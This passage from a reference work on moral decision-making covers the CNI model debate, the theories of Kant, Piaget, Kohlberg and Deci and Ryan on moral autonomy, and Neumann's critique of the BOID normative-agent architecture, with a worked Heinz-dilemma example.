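The model has produced some plausible findings. In traditional dilemmas, people with more psychopathic traits give more utilitarian answers, which is odd because psychopathy is not usually associated with concern for the greater good. In one of the 2017 studies, participants low in psychopathy had a *C* of 0.27 and an *N* of 0.36, while those high in psychopathy had a *C* of 0.13 and an *N* of 0.00. The highly psychopathic participants therefore responded less to both consequences and norms. Cronbach and Meehl would have counted this difference between known groups as evidence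 for the model.

### The dispute over what N measures

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, doubted that the three parameters measure what their names suggest. They questioned separating *N* from *I* because reluctance to act can be a moral principle. Doctors learn the rule "first, do no harm", and someone who applied it to every dilemma would seem merely to prefer inaction.

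They also argued that the reversed dilemmas replace a strong norm with a weaker one. Most people think killing a patient is much worse than failing to stop another surgeon from killing one. Stopping a colleague can also have its own consequences, such as retaliation or damage to lines of authority. A participant who kills no one but lets the other surgeon proceed may care about norms as much as anyone, but the model would still assign her a lower *N*.

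Participants may not agree with the researchers about what the norm is. In one of the original dilemmas, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless they receive a ransom. The researchers assumed that a norm requires payment to save the journalist, but many people believe that one should never pay kidnappers. Baron and Goodwin asked 100 people what should be done in this and other dilemmas, which option had the better outcome, and which option a moral rule favoured. They counted an answer as "perverse" if it went against both the norm and the consequences. In the version of the ransom dilemma where both were meant to oppose vetoing the payment, 26 per cent of answers were perverse by the researchers' classification, but only 7 per cent by the participants' own. In the version where both were meant to favour approving the payment, the rates were 32 and 4 per cent.

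These participants mostly followed their own view of the rule or the outcome. Some may have adjusted that view to fit a choice they had already made, as Baron and Goodwin acknowledge for dilemmas where norm and consequences conflict. Still, given these numbers, it is hard to attribute all the perverse answers to a general preference for action or inaction.

In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied that the critics had confused behaviour with the mental processes behind it. *N* measures how far people's answers change when the norm changes from forbidding an action to requiring one. Conscious thoughts about norms might cause the change, but so might an emotional reaction to causing harm, "or something entirely different". Participants therefore need only answer as if they agreed with the researchers about the norms. Gawronski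 and colleagues call such answers "rule-conforming", whether or not they are also "rule-following".

As evidence that people do answer in this way, they pointed out that the model had fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies. *N* was also above zero in every study, except among the highly psychopathic participants. They conceded that some of their labels were misleading and that a preference for inaction could count as deontological. They also found that changing the norm in the ransom dilemma had no significant effect on the answers in six of eight studies, and had the opposite of the expected effect in the other two. They advised researchers to drop the dilemma, but when they dropped it themselves, 23 of their 24 comparisons between groups or conditions came out as before.

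In a response under the same main title, Baron and Goodwin (2021) accepted that the model fits fairly well, but argued that it can fit and still give the wrong parameter values. In one of their numerical examples, people choose action in 50 and 10 per cent of cases where a norm forbids it, and in 90 and 50 per cent where a norm requires it, which gives a *C* of 0.40 and an *N* of 0.67. Now suppose that the norms requiring action are weaker, and action in those dilemmas drops to 70 and 30 per cent. *C* stays at 0.40 but *N* falls to 0.33, even though only the dilemmas have changed and people are as sensitive to norms as before. The model fits perfectly in both cases, because the two percentages in each pair always differ by 40 points.

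This example seriously weakens the argument from good fit. A researcher who finds a lower *N* in one group needs other evidence that both groups understood the dilemmas in the same way, though the example does not show that any published result is wrong. Clearer dilemmas would help, but if nobody gave a perverse answer, *N* would be 1 and nobody could estimate *I*, because the model would attribute every answer to consequences or norms.

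The order of the steps matters too. If norms come before consequences in the model, the four proportions in the table above give an *N* of 0.45 and a *C* of about 0.45. Norms then seem as influential as consequences, whereas with the usual order they seem more than twice as influential. Both versions fit the data equally well. Gawronski and colleagues agree that the order is arbitrary, but report that it made little difference to their comparisons between groups or conditions. Both orders gave the same result on statistical significance in 21 of 24 comparisons, and the same direction for every difference the researchers interpret. Such comparisons are therefore safer than a claim that people care more about norms than about consequences.

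Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* (2023), tested one of the model's disputed assumptions, that *C* and *N* are the same for all four versions of a dilemma. They let participants skip a dilemma as well as answer it, which gave them enough information to check the assumption, and it failed. The model still has defenders, and Gawronski and Ng, in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), reviewed the research that uses it. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026), have since proposed a revised model that allows for people who feel torn between the two responses. They also used an argumentative task to find out which moral views participants hold on reflection.

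The two sides agree more about the meaning of *N* than the tone of their exchange suggests. Suppose three participants all refuse to kill the comatose patient and would all stop the other surgeon, whatever the consequences. One believes the patient has a right to live, another is afraid of prison, and the third feels sick at the thought of the operation. Their answers are identical, so the model assigns each of them an *N* of 1. Holmes's "bad man" could also get a perfect score, as long as the law agreed with the norm. So could a one-line program that looks up whether an action is forbidden or required.

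Gawronski and colleagues can accept all this because they define *N* by behaviour. But "sensitivity to moral norms" seems to describe a person's mind, and the finding about psychopathy is interesting mainly if readers take it that way. A low *N* doesn't show whether someone is ignorant of society's standards or indifferent to them. To find out why psychopathic participants answer as they do, Luke and Gawronski also asked people what they thought society considered right. The psychopathic participants seemed to misunderstand society's standards in some respects, and to know them but not care in others.

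### When does construct validity matter?

Whether a modeller needs to know why agents conform depends on what the model is for. In a city where nearly all drivers stop at red lights, one simulation might represent drivers as comparing the time saved with the expected fine, and another as accepting the rule. A modeller could calibrate both to last year's traffic and get the same queues. Either would do for forecasting next month's queues if the roads and policing stayed the same.

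If the council plans to halve the number of patrols, the two simulations may give very different forecasts. Many of the drivers who calculate will start to run red lights, while drivers who accept the rule will mostly continue to stop. The modeller cannot tell from last year's data which forecast to trust, because the police presence hardly varied. A good fit under existing conditions is therefore a poor guide to policies that change those conditions, and the modeller also needs evidence that the mechanism in the program resembles the one in real drivers.

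A model used to explain behaviour needs construct validity even if nobody plans to use it to change anything. A sociologist who asks why most people keep a norm wants to know whether they fear punishment, copy their neighbours or think the norm is right. If her model produces the right level of obedience for the wrong reason, it doesn't answer her question. Neumann had this kind of research in mind when he argued that well-founded agents would provide a separate check on a simulation's large-scale results.

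He thought usefulness mattered more than validity for engineering. The robots that keep to the right in a corridor have done their job if they reach their goals without colliding. It does not matter that no human pedestrian decides the same way, and an engineer can test the robots without a theory of internalisation.

An engineer may need to understand a machine's mechanism if the machine will meet situations that nobody has tested. Mercuur and colleagues found that their simulated agents' norms sometimes drifted away from where they had started, and away from human behaviour, as the agents adjusted to one another. They warn that the same could happen to AI systems designed around values and norms. An engineer who advertises a machine as capable of moral reasoning is also making a claim about how it reaches its decisions, and a record of good behaviour is not enough to support that claim.

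## What would count as autonomous moral reasoning?

Judging whether a program reasons morally for itself requires some account of what that involves. Neumann relied on self-determination theory and on Kohlberg's stages of moral judgement, which build on Kant and Piaget. All these accounts contrast doing the right thing under outside pressure with doing it on grounds one accepts. They disagree about what the grounds must be and how an observer could detect them.

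### Kant's self-given law

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant called a will autonomous if it is a law to itself. A will that takes its law from elsewhere, whether from a ruler's command or from a desire, is heteronomous. Kant describes a shopkeeper who never overcharges an inexperienced customer because honesty is good for business. If cheating were more profitable, this shopkeeper would have no reason to be honest.

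People who give themselves a law cannot make up any rule they like. Kant asks them to state the principle behind an intended action and consider whether they could will that everyone act on it. Suppose a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. If everyone in need did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and his own would get him nothing. He can work this out himself, without asking a priest or a judge.

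G. W. F. Hegel objected that the test has no content of its own. A world in which everybody steals would have no property, but that is a problem only for someone who already thinks property should exist. The result also depends on how narrowly a person describes the principle. "Make false promises when you need money" fails, but the same principle limited to one lender on one afternoon might pass.

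Kant thought experience could never prove that anyone had acted purely from duty, because self-interest might always be a hidden motive. Psychologists who wanted to study moral autonomy therefore had to look for signs of it in something they could record.

### Piaget and the game of marbles

Jean Piaget began *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) with marbles, a game that children run largely by themselves. He asked Swiss boys how to play, where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them. Crain (1985) reports in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* that Piaget found children under 10 or 11 regarded rules in general as fixed and thought they came from adults or God. Older children thought people could change a rule if everyone agreed.

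Piaget called the younger children's morality heteronomous and the older children's autonomous. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, explain that the two also differ over fairness, which means obeying authority in heteronomous morality and cooperating on terms agreed between equals in autonomous morality.

Piaget thought that dealing with other children drives this change. A child who respects an adult may accept a rule just because the adult laid it down. Nobody has that authority among equals, so children who want to keep playing must consider how the game looks to the others (psychologists call this role-taking) and find terms that everyone accepts. Piaget therefore favoured democratic methods in schools and opposed the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who he thought wanted teachers to hand rules down. Kohlberg later decided that Piaget had somewhat caricatured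 Durkheim, who also wanted children to understand the rules and choose freely to follow them.

Piaget's evidence had weaknesses. In one of his stories, a boy breaks 15 cups while trying to help his mother, and another breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children tended to think the first boy had done worse, and Piaget inferred that they judged by consequences rather than intentions. But the boys differ in both their intentions and the damage they cause. A child may understand what both boys meant to do and still be more impressed by 15 broken cups. Later researchers kept the damage the same and found that much younger children took intentions into account. The interviews also could not establish the role of play among peers, because older children differ from younger ones in many ways besides how long they have played with others.

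### Kohlberg and the Heinz dilemma

Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's method to adolescents, beginning in the 1950s with boys in Chicago aged 10, 13 and 16. In his best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. A dose costs him $200 to make, and he charges $2,000. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half the price. The druggist refuses to sell it for less or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks in and steals it. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have stolen the drug, and then kept asking why.

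He sorted the answers into six stages on three levels. The examples in this table follow Crain.

| Level | Stage | What makes an action right | A typical view of Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | Stealing is bad because he will get punished |
| Preconventional | 2 | Serving one's interests and making fair deals | He may steal if he wants his wife to live, but need not if he would like a younger one |
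| Conventional | 3 | Being a good person and caring for those close to one | A loving husband would do it, and the druggist is greedy |
| Conventional | 4 | Doing one's duty and maintaining social order | His motives are good, but there would be chaos if everyone broke the law for good motives |
| Postconventional | 5 | Upholding rights and procedures that any good society needs | The right to life outweighs property, even if the dying person is a stranger |
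| Postconventional | 6 | Following principles that are just from everyone's position | Even the druggist would put life first if he did not know whether he would be the one dying |

Kohlberg scored people's reasons because their verdicts reveal little about their stage of moral reasoning. Children at Stage 1 and adults at Stage 4 both tend to condemn Heinz's theft as illegal, but only the adults can explain what laws do for a society. A Stage 1 child can also defend Heinz by saying that he won't get punished, because he asked first and didn't steal anything big.

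A scorer cannot rely on moral vocabulary. People at Stage 4 often mention a "right to life", but they base it on the authority of their religion or social group, and would presumably value property more if the group did. The interviewer therefore asks further questions, such as how a judge should treat Heinz. One young man at Stage 5 replied that the judge should uphold the law but punish Heinz lightly.

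Kohlberg, like Piaget, believed that people reach a new stage by working through moral problems with others. If a man argues that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it, a friend might point out that Nazi Germany was well organised. He then has to find a better argument or a better position. Some experiments support this. When Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt led 12 weekly discussions of moral dilemmas, over half of the sixth-graders moved up a full stage. Later experiments usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, but these were still larger than in the control groups. Elliot Turiel found only slight changes in children who merely listened to adults' moral judgements.

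### How good is the evidence for the stages?

Kohlberg held that people go through the stages in order and never skip one, although many stop early. In his first interviews the younger boys were mostly at lower stages, but this did not show that any boy had moved up a stage. When two early studies retested the same teenagers every three years, some seemed to skip a stage, and some went backwards.

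Kohlberg decided that his scoring depended too much on the content of the answers, so he and his colleagues rewrote the manual using interviews with seven boys from the original sample. In 1983 Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported the results for 51 other boys, whom they had retested every three or four years over two decades. No boy skipped a stage, and only about 6 per cent showed signs of regressing. According to Crain, four other longitudinal studies found similar results, though in two of them more people regressed, up to 15 per cent.

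This is fairly strong evidence for the order, especially as the 51 boys were not the ones Kohlberg had used to revise the manual. However, he revised the manual because the old one had failed to produce the sequence he expected. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to blame the test when a prediction fails, but the new test then needs support from other kinds of evidence. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues argue in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999) that a measure of moral judgement should meet several criteria of validity, not only show people moving up step by step.

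Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) tested the order without interviews. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, they asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort statements typical of the stages by moral sophistication. The students' rankings confirmed the hierarchy.

Results from the Defining Issues Test, in which people rate and rank ready-made considerations about a dilemma, are less consistent. *Stage structure in objective moral judgments* (Davison, Robbins and Swanson, 1978) reported that scores largely followed Kohlberg's order, although some participants gave Stage 2 reasons more weight than he would have predicted. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated the analysis in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* with 234 people, including a more representative group of adults, and found no clear order.

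People can also recognise a good argument before they can produce one. Adolescents who heard arguments from different stages preferred the highest one, whether or not they fully understood it. A person may therefore get credit on a ranking task for reasoning that she admires but does not use.

### Why Stage 6 disappeared

The new manual was stricter, and it changed the findings about adult morality. Stage 4 became dominant only when the boys had reached their twenties and thirties. Stage 5 first appeared in their mid-twenties and never became common.

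Kohlberg removed Stage 6 from the manual because he and others had not found people who consistently reasoned at that stage, and he had concluded that his dilemmas could not separate it from Stage 5. He began to call it a "theoretical stage" and to score all postconventional answers as Stage 5. In 1985, Crain described this as temporary, but the standard manual published in 1987 still had no Stage 6. In a chapter published after his death, Kohlberg and two co-authors continued to defend the stage as an ideal.

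The lack of people at the highest stages was a serious problem because Kohlberg had defined the whole sequence in terms of those stages. He had also modelled Stage 6 on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Many philosophers rejected Rawls's theory and saw no reason for psychologists to treat agreement with it as maturity.

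Rest and colleagues responded with a looser definition, in which postconventional thinkers base moral obligations on shared ideals that they are willing to debate and test for consistency. Conservatives, libertarians and followers of Rawls can all meet this definition, but it excludes people who base their obligations on a claim to know God's will.

In *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* (1994), Sonnert and Commons went further and redefined Stage 6 as a property of discussion between people. If they are right, neither an individual person nor a single simulated agent could be at Stage 6.

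### Care, culture and convention

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had mistaken a typically male concern with rights and justice for the whole of morality. In one of her interviews, 11-year-old Amy thought Heinz should neither steal the drug nor let his wife die, but should talk to the druggist and find another way. Someone scoring how Amy ranks life against property may miss that she is trying to keep everyone's relationships intact.

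Gilligan was largely wrong that Kohlberg's scoring is biased against women. Snarey and Samuelson report that the standardised scoring system has no significant bias against them, and that women do very slightly better than men on the Defining Issues Test. However, they think she was right that care is a distinct moral concern and that Kohlberg's dilemmas and manual do not represent it adequately, although both men and women use it in their moral reasoning.

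Evidence from other cultures is similarly mixed. In a 1985 review of 45 studies in 27 countries, Snarey found the first four stages in almost every cultural group, and some principled reasoning in complex societies with elaborate education systems, including India, Japan and Taiwan. Adults in isolated villages rarely scored above Stage 3. Kohlberg argued that care and empathy work well where everyone knows everyone else, so people there have little reason to develop a theory of law. But Snarey and Samuelson also describe genuine ethical principles, found outside the Western middle class, that are missing from Kohlberg's scoring manual. Some people may have scored low because they reasoned from such principles.

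Turiel, the student who had tested the effect of listening to adults, came to doubt that young children derive all morality from authority. He and his colleagues asked children about moral rules, such as a ban on hitting, and conventional ones, such as how to address a teacher. Even children of three or four tend to think that hitting would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but they accept that a teacher can change a convention. Rest and colleagues still believe that adolescents and adults move from conventional to postconventional thinking in sequence, rather than just applying separate ideas to separate kinds of rule. A four-year-old can insist that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher permits without having worked out a theory of rights, so independence from authority on a single question is weak evidence of principled reasoning.

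### Do the reasons produce the judgement?

Kohlberg assumed that people who explain a moral judgement are describing how they reached it. Rest and colleagues point to research suggesting that people often cannot describe how they reach their judgements. In one experiment, psychologists flashed irregular polygons so briefly that participants could not recognise them afterwards. The participants still preferred them to new ones and could not explain why.

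Rest and colleagues also noticed that interviewees tended to echo the researcher's favourite theory. Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like Rawls, and Gilligan's sounded like feminist writers. Youniss and Yates reported that the young people they interviewed did not deliberate about their moral actions at all.

Jonathan Haidt argued more generally in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards, much as a lawyer looks for arguments for a client. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and are glad they did it. Many people condemn the siblings and mention the risk of deformed children. When an interviewer reminds these people of the contraception, they try another reason, and eventually some say they just know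 it is wrong.

These people may have had better reasons than Haidt thought. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that many participants did not believe the siblings would come to no harm. For those participants, worry about harm may have been the real reason they condemned the act. Haidt also gave reasoning some role. He thought people occasionally argue themselves out of an intuition and more often change one another's intuitions in conversation, which is close to the process Piaget and Kohlberg had in mind.

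Kohlberg's interviews also don't show whether people act on what they say. Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and found that moral reasoning and behaviour were related overall, but that other factors affected how closely. One such factor may be how much a person cares about acting on her judgements.

Kohlberg and his colleagues found a better predictor when they divided answers into two types. Snarey and Samuelson list nine criteria, drawn from Piaget and Kant, that separate heteronomous "Type A" from autonomous "Type B" reasoning. Type B reasoners rank their moral values clearly, treat others as ends in themselves, do not rely on authority or tradition, and see rules as adaptable. They can also view the dilemma from other people's positions. Type B becomes more common with age and at higher stages, but both types occur at nearly every stage researchers have scored, so someone may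 reason autonomously without being a sophisticated reasoner.

The most striking evidence comes from 26 students who took part in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. An experimenter in a white coat told each of them to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. None of the students with Type A reasoning refused to continue, compared with 18 per cent of those the researchers could not classify clearly and 86 per cent of those with Type B reasoning, regardless of stage.

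The difference is very large, but the three groups had only 26 people in total, so some of these percentages must represent only a handful of students. The measure also has a problem, because one of its nine criteria is that the person chooses the solution generally seen as just. Scorers who apply this criterion give credit for the verdict, which Kohlberg had tried to keep out of his stages. Type B may therefore predict good behaviour partly because the scorers looked for good decisions in the interviews.

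A woman whom Kohlberg called Joan shows what he hoped to find. In her interview, she considered the Heinz dilemma from each person's position in turn. She had worked with juvenile wards of a court, and once let a girl in her care escape to a better place in another state and gave her the bus fare. This was against the law, and she lost her job for it.

### Self-determination theory

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan approached autonomy from the study of motivation. They call an activity intrinsically motivated if people do it because they find it interesting or enjoyable. People rarely follow norms for that reason, so the motivation begins as extrinsic, but they can make it their own to different degrees. Take a driver who waits at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning:

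- **External regulation:** she waits because there is a camera.
- **Introjection:** she waits because she would feel guilty if she drove on, or because she is proud of never having run a light.
- **Identification:** she waits because she accepts the purpose of the rule and thinks that preventing accidents is worth the minute it costs her.
- **Integration:** she waits because this concern for other people's safety fits with her other values and is part of who she is. It also affects how she parks and how she talks to her children about roads.

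Deci and Ryan class even the integrated driver as extrinsically motivated, because she does not enjoy waiting, but they still regard her as autonomous. The introjected driver has taken in the rule without accepting it, and in effect polices herself.

Kant might have judged these drivers differently. He described a man who used to help others gladly but has lost all sympathy through grief, and who now helps only because he recognises a duty. Kant thought the man's action had moral worth only after this change. Deci and Ryan would ask whether the man still values helping or is just forcing himself.

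Ryan and James Connell tested the order of the types in 1989 by asking children why they did things like homework. Children were more likely to give reasons of two neighbouring types, such as introjected and external or introjected and identified, than reasons from opposite ends of the scale, as one would expect if the types lie on a continuum. Some later researchers have questioned the continuum on statistical grounds, and all these studies, like Kohlberg's interviews, rely on people's reports of their own reasons.

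### Do rewards undermine motivation?

Deci and Ryan also have experimental evidence that outside pressure can weaken existing motivation. In a 1973 study, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some preschool children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens. One or two weeks later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no reward.

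In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan combined 128 such experiments in a meta-analysis. The outcome was how much people kept doing the activity when they were free to stop. They measured each effect as *d*, the difference between the averages of the rewarded and unrewarded groups divided by the standard deviation.

| What people received | Effect on free-choice behaviour (*d*) |
|---|---|
| A reward for taking part | −0.40 |
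| A reward for finishing the task | −0.36 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 |
| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.40 is moderate. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, about 66 per cent of unrewarded people would score above the average for rewarded people.

In a 1994 meta-analysis, Judy Cameron and David Pierce had found no general harm from rewards, and only a small negative effect when people expected a tangible reward just for taking part. Deci, Koestner and Ryan objected that this analysis included dull tasks, for which people had little motivation to lose. When Cameron and her colleagues later separated interesting tasks from dull ones, they found that rewards could reduce motivation for interesting tasks but increased it for dull ones. They still rejected the idea that the harm was pervasive. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about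 how often the harmful conditions occur in schools and workplaces.

Most of these experiments involved puzzles or drawings, so they are only indirect evidence about morality. In a more relevant study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Many parents may have felt bad about keeping the staff waiting until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. An agent that simply adds a fine to its other reasons for punctuality could not reproduce this result.

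### Two measures of autonomy

Kohlberg and his followers measured the form of people's justifications, whereas Deci and Ryan measured where their motivation comes from. One person can score high on one and low on the other. A lawyer might give a flawless Stage 5 defence of Heinz, which is postconventional, but keep her promises only because she dreads being thought dishonest, which is introjected motivation. Her aunt might look after sick neighbours because caring for people is central to who she is, which is integrated motivation, but give a Stage 3 answer about Heinz, saying that a good husband would not let his wife die.

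The psychologists would therefore disagree about which woman is more autonomous, and a modeller who wants to represent "autonomy" has to decide which of these properties to program. Neither property is enough for autonomous moral reasoning. The lawyer's good argument may have nothing to do with how she acts, and a person can integrate a cruel norm without ever examining it. Someone brought up to despise another caste, for example, might hold that attitude calmly and in line with everything else he values.

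### Five requirements

The following list is this reference's own synthesis of these accounts and the objections to them. An agent that reasons morally for itself:

1. complies with the norms it accepts even without sanctions
2. settles conflicts between obligations by a more general principle
3. can revise or reject a norm for a reason
4. chooses because of the reason it gives
5. acquired this capacity through development, which is the disputed requirement.

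Many adults would fail some of these requirements much of the time, so a realistic model of a town should contain plenty of people who obey out of fear or habit. A model has to meet all the requirements only if its author claims that it represents autonomous moral reasoning.

**Compliance without sanctions** excludes Kant's shopkeeper and the driver who stops at the light because of the camera. A researcher can test for it by removing the camera, but a driver who stops from habit would also pass, as would a program that cannot do anything else. The introjected driver is harder to classify because her penalty is internal. If she stops only because she fears guilt, she is still avoiding a sanction.

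Heinz's defenders appeal to **a more general principle** when they argue that life matters more than property, and that principle has to cover more than the conflict at hand. A list that ranks "save a life" above "do not steal" gives an answer about Heinz, but it does not help someone who must break a promise to a friend to look after an injured stranger. A person who understands why life outranks property can work out an answer to the new case. Given the evidence on gender and culture, the principle could just as well be one of care or loyalty as one of rights. Some philosophers, notably Jonathan Dancy, doubt that good moral judgement needs general principles. They would replace this requirement with the ability to see which considerations matter in each new situation.

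**Revising a norm for a reason** requires a reason that concerns the norm's merits, for instance that it now injures the people it was meant to protect. Someone who stops queueing because everyone else has stopped has changed her behaviour without finding anything wrong with the rule. Piaget's older children could go further, by proposing a new rule and trying to get the other players to agree to it. The requirement is also the main safeguard against the integrated but cruel norm, because a person who holds one must at least be able to take an objection seriously.

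Haidt's challenge applies to the requirement of **choosing because of the reason given**. Suppose someone says Heinz was right to steal the drug because a life was at stake. The researcher can change the story so that the drug only cures baldness. If the person still approves of the theft, the value of life was probably not the real reason. If the researcher instead makes the dying woman a stranger and the person no longer approves, the real reason may have been Heinz's love for his wife. A person can pass this test without slow or conscious deliberation. An experienced nurse may refuse at once to give a dangerous dose because of a principle she thought through years ago. She meets the requirement if she would have given the dose had it been safe.

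The accounts disagree about whether autonomy depends on how a person's moral reasoning developed. Piaget and Kohlberg thought that people come to understand moral reasons by arguing with others and finding their own views inadequate. On their view, someone who was simply given the conclusions might repeat them without understanding them, like the adolescents who preferred arguments they could not fully follow. Kant's definition of an autonomous will does not require any particular history.

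Alfred Mele (1995) gives an example that makes an agent's history seem important. Ann is a hard-working professor who formed her own values. Her colleague Beth has other priorities, until brainwashers secretly give her values just like Ann's. The two women now deliberate in the same way, but Mele argues that Beth is not autonomous with respect to her new values. The example is persuasive largely because the brainwashers destroyed values Beth already had, without her consent. An agent that never had other values has not lost anything in this way, and if it met the other four requirements, it would be hard to say what its reasoning lacked. A modeller who wants to explain how children become autonomous adults needs to represent development in any case, because development is part of that target system.

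## Does an agent with a separate set of obligations reason autonomously?

Neumann's answer in 2010 was no. He took BOID as his main example because many other designs for normative agents also store obligations in a component of their own. His argument has five steps:

1. People who have internalised a norm follow it even when nobody forces them to. A model of how norms hold a society together therefore has to represent internalisation.
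2. BOID's obligations come from outside the agent, stay fixed, and matter only when they conflict with its desires.
3. This design sets the individual against society, as Émile Durkheim and Sigmund Freud did in their theories of internalisation.
4. According to self-determination theory, a norm that remains separate from a person's own goals is introjected at most.
5. People are morally autonomous only when norms have become part of who they are. BOID agents therefore do not represent moral autonomy.

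Broersen and colleagues kept obligations separate to make agents autonomous, meaning able to break rules. Neumann was concerned with moral autonomy and saw the same separation as a sign that the agents lack it.

### Are BOID's obligations external and fixed?

Broersen and colleagues themselves call obligations "external" motivations and desires "internal" ones. It is less clear whether the obligations are fixed. The program updates all four components at the end of each round of deliberation, so an agent could acquire or drop an obligation at that point. But the paper explains this update only for intentions, where the outcome the agent has just chosen supplies its prior intentions for the next round. An agent can also derive one obligation from another, as when someone who has to go and help her neighbours may also have to tell them she is coming. However, the programmer must have written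 both rules, so Neumann is right that the agent develops no norms of its own.

Neumann goes too far when he says that obligations have an effect only if they conflict with desires. The selfish diner's apology is a counterexample. He could reply that she would also apologise if the programmer had stored the rule that makes her do so among her desires. Storing obligations separately changes her behaviour only when they conflict with her desires, and he thinks a designer who adds a separate component for obligations must expect such conflicts.

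### Durkheim and Freud

Durkheim thought that people are born with only selfish drives, and that society adds a second, moral part through upbringing. This upbringing is coercive, and a child has internalised a norm when she no longer feels the coercion. For example, a boy whose parents make him greet visitors will eventually greet them unprompted, without feeling forced to. In his 2008 survey, Neumann quotes Durkheim's description of norms as the "casting mould" of individual action.

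Freud divided the mind into three parts. The id wants immediate pleasure. The super-ego contains society's moral code and makes people feel guilty or ashamed when they break it. The ego tries to satisfy both while coping with the outside world. Freud thought that children acquire the super-ego largely by identifying with the parents who forbid and punish them.

BOID's desires can be read as the id and its obligations as the super-ego. The basic version has no ego, because a fixed order of priority settles every conflict, but the full version has a component for choosing between outcomes, which is closer to an ego. Neumann compares all three accounts to the Nuremberg Funnel, an old German image of a teacher pouring knowledge into a pupil's head, because in each of them the mind takes in norms without being changed by them.

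The resemblance does not show that BOID is wrong. A programmer may store obligations separately just to record violations, without believing that people are at odds with society. Durkheim also fits the image less well than Neumann suggests, because he wanted children to understand society's rules and accept them freely.

Neumann held that modellers choose between perspectives, not between true and false theories, so he needs a reason to judge BOID by self-determination theory instead of by Freud's theory. The reason he gives is that Durkheim and Freud no longer represent the state of research. A better reason may be that BOID's designers describe their agents as autonomous, and it is hard to explain how anyone could follow norms autonomously if norms are only a pressure that society has planted inside people.

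### Is introjection the right comparison?

Neumann reaches this classification mainly by elimination. The players in Axelrod's simulation respond only to punishment, and Neumann places them at external regulation. A BOID agent has internalized the norm further, since it contains the norm and may follow it even when no one would punish a violation. But the norm is not among the agent's own goals, so the agent has not integrated it.

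This leaves identification and introjection. People who identify with a norm accept its purpose, and the original BOID does not represent the purpose of a rule, so Neumann can exclude identification. Introjection fits in part, because BOID represents a norm that is neither outside the agent nor among its goals. But introjected people obey out of guilt or pride, and the diner who puts obligations first has no such feelings. She refrains from smoking because one rule has a lower number than another.

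Kant might have objected to treating the separation of obligations from desires as a failure of autonomy in itself. His grieving man helps others out of duty alone. If that duty became one more desire, the distinction Kant cared about would disappear. Neumann could answer that "desire" in BOID covers any internal motivation, including a self-imposed duty. But then finding a norm among an agent's desires doesn't show why the agent accepts it.

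### The Heinz dilemma in BOID

Neumann's strongest evidence comes from the Heinz dilemma. An agent's type in BOID depends on how its components rank, but Heinz's two duties are both obligations. A simple version of his program could contain these rules:

- **Obligation 1:** if someone is dying, I save her.
- **Obligation 2:** if something belongs to someone else, I do not steal it.
- **Belief 1:** if I save her, I steal the drug.
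- **Belief 2:** if I do not steal the drug, I do not save her.

The programmer has to write both beliefs because BOID cannot derive one from the other. Without Belief 2, Heinz could end up with the impossible plan of saving his wife without stealing anything.

| Step | Obligation 1 has the lower number | Obligation 2 has the lower number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "she is dying", "the drug is the druggist's" | "she is dying", "the drug is the druggist's" |
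| 1 | Obligation 1 adds "save her" | Obligation 2 adds "do not steal" |
| 2 | Belief 1 adds "steal" | Belief 2 adds "do not save her" |
| 3 | Obligation 2 is inapplicable because the set contains "steal" | Obligation 1 is inapplicable because the set contains "do not save her" |
| Result | He steals the drug | He lets her die |

Whether obligations rank above or below desires makes no difference to either result, because Heinz has no relevant desire. The order would matter if he had one. If his desires came first and he wanted his wife to live, he would steal the drug, but if he preferred a younger wife, the same program would make him let her die. Kohlberg would have placed both decisions at Stage 2, where people serve their own interests.

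So the choice between the two duties depends on the numbers the programmer assigns to the obligations. In one of Broersen and colleagues' prototypes, the program settles conflicts within a component by applying the rules in the order they appear in the file, so whether Heinz steals the drug or lets his wife die would depend on which obligation the programmer listed first.

The full architecture can give both obligations the same number and produce both outcomes, but it then needs a way to select one. Several of the methods Broersen and colleagues suggest would end in a tie, because each outcome satisfies one obligation and applies one belief. A random draw would break the tie without giving Heinz a reason. Counting satisfied desires would make the decision depend on what he wants. Broersen and colleagues also mention attaching gains and losses to the rules, but someone would have to decide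 how much a life is worth compared with a stolen drug.

In their 2005 article, Broersen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of components resolves only conflicts between components. Each component resolves its internal conflicts by itself, through a process the other components have no access to.

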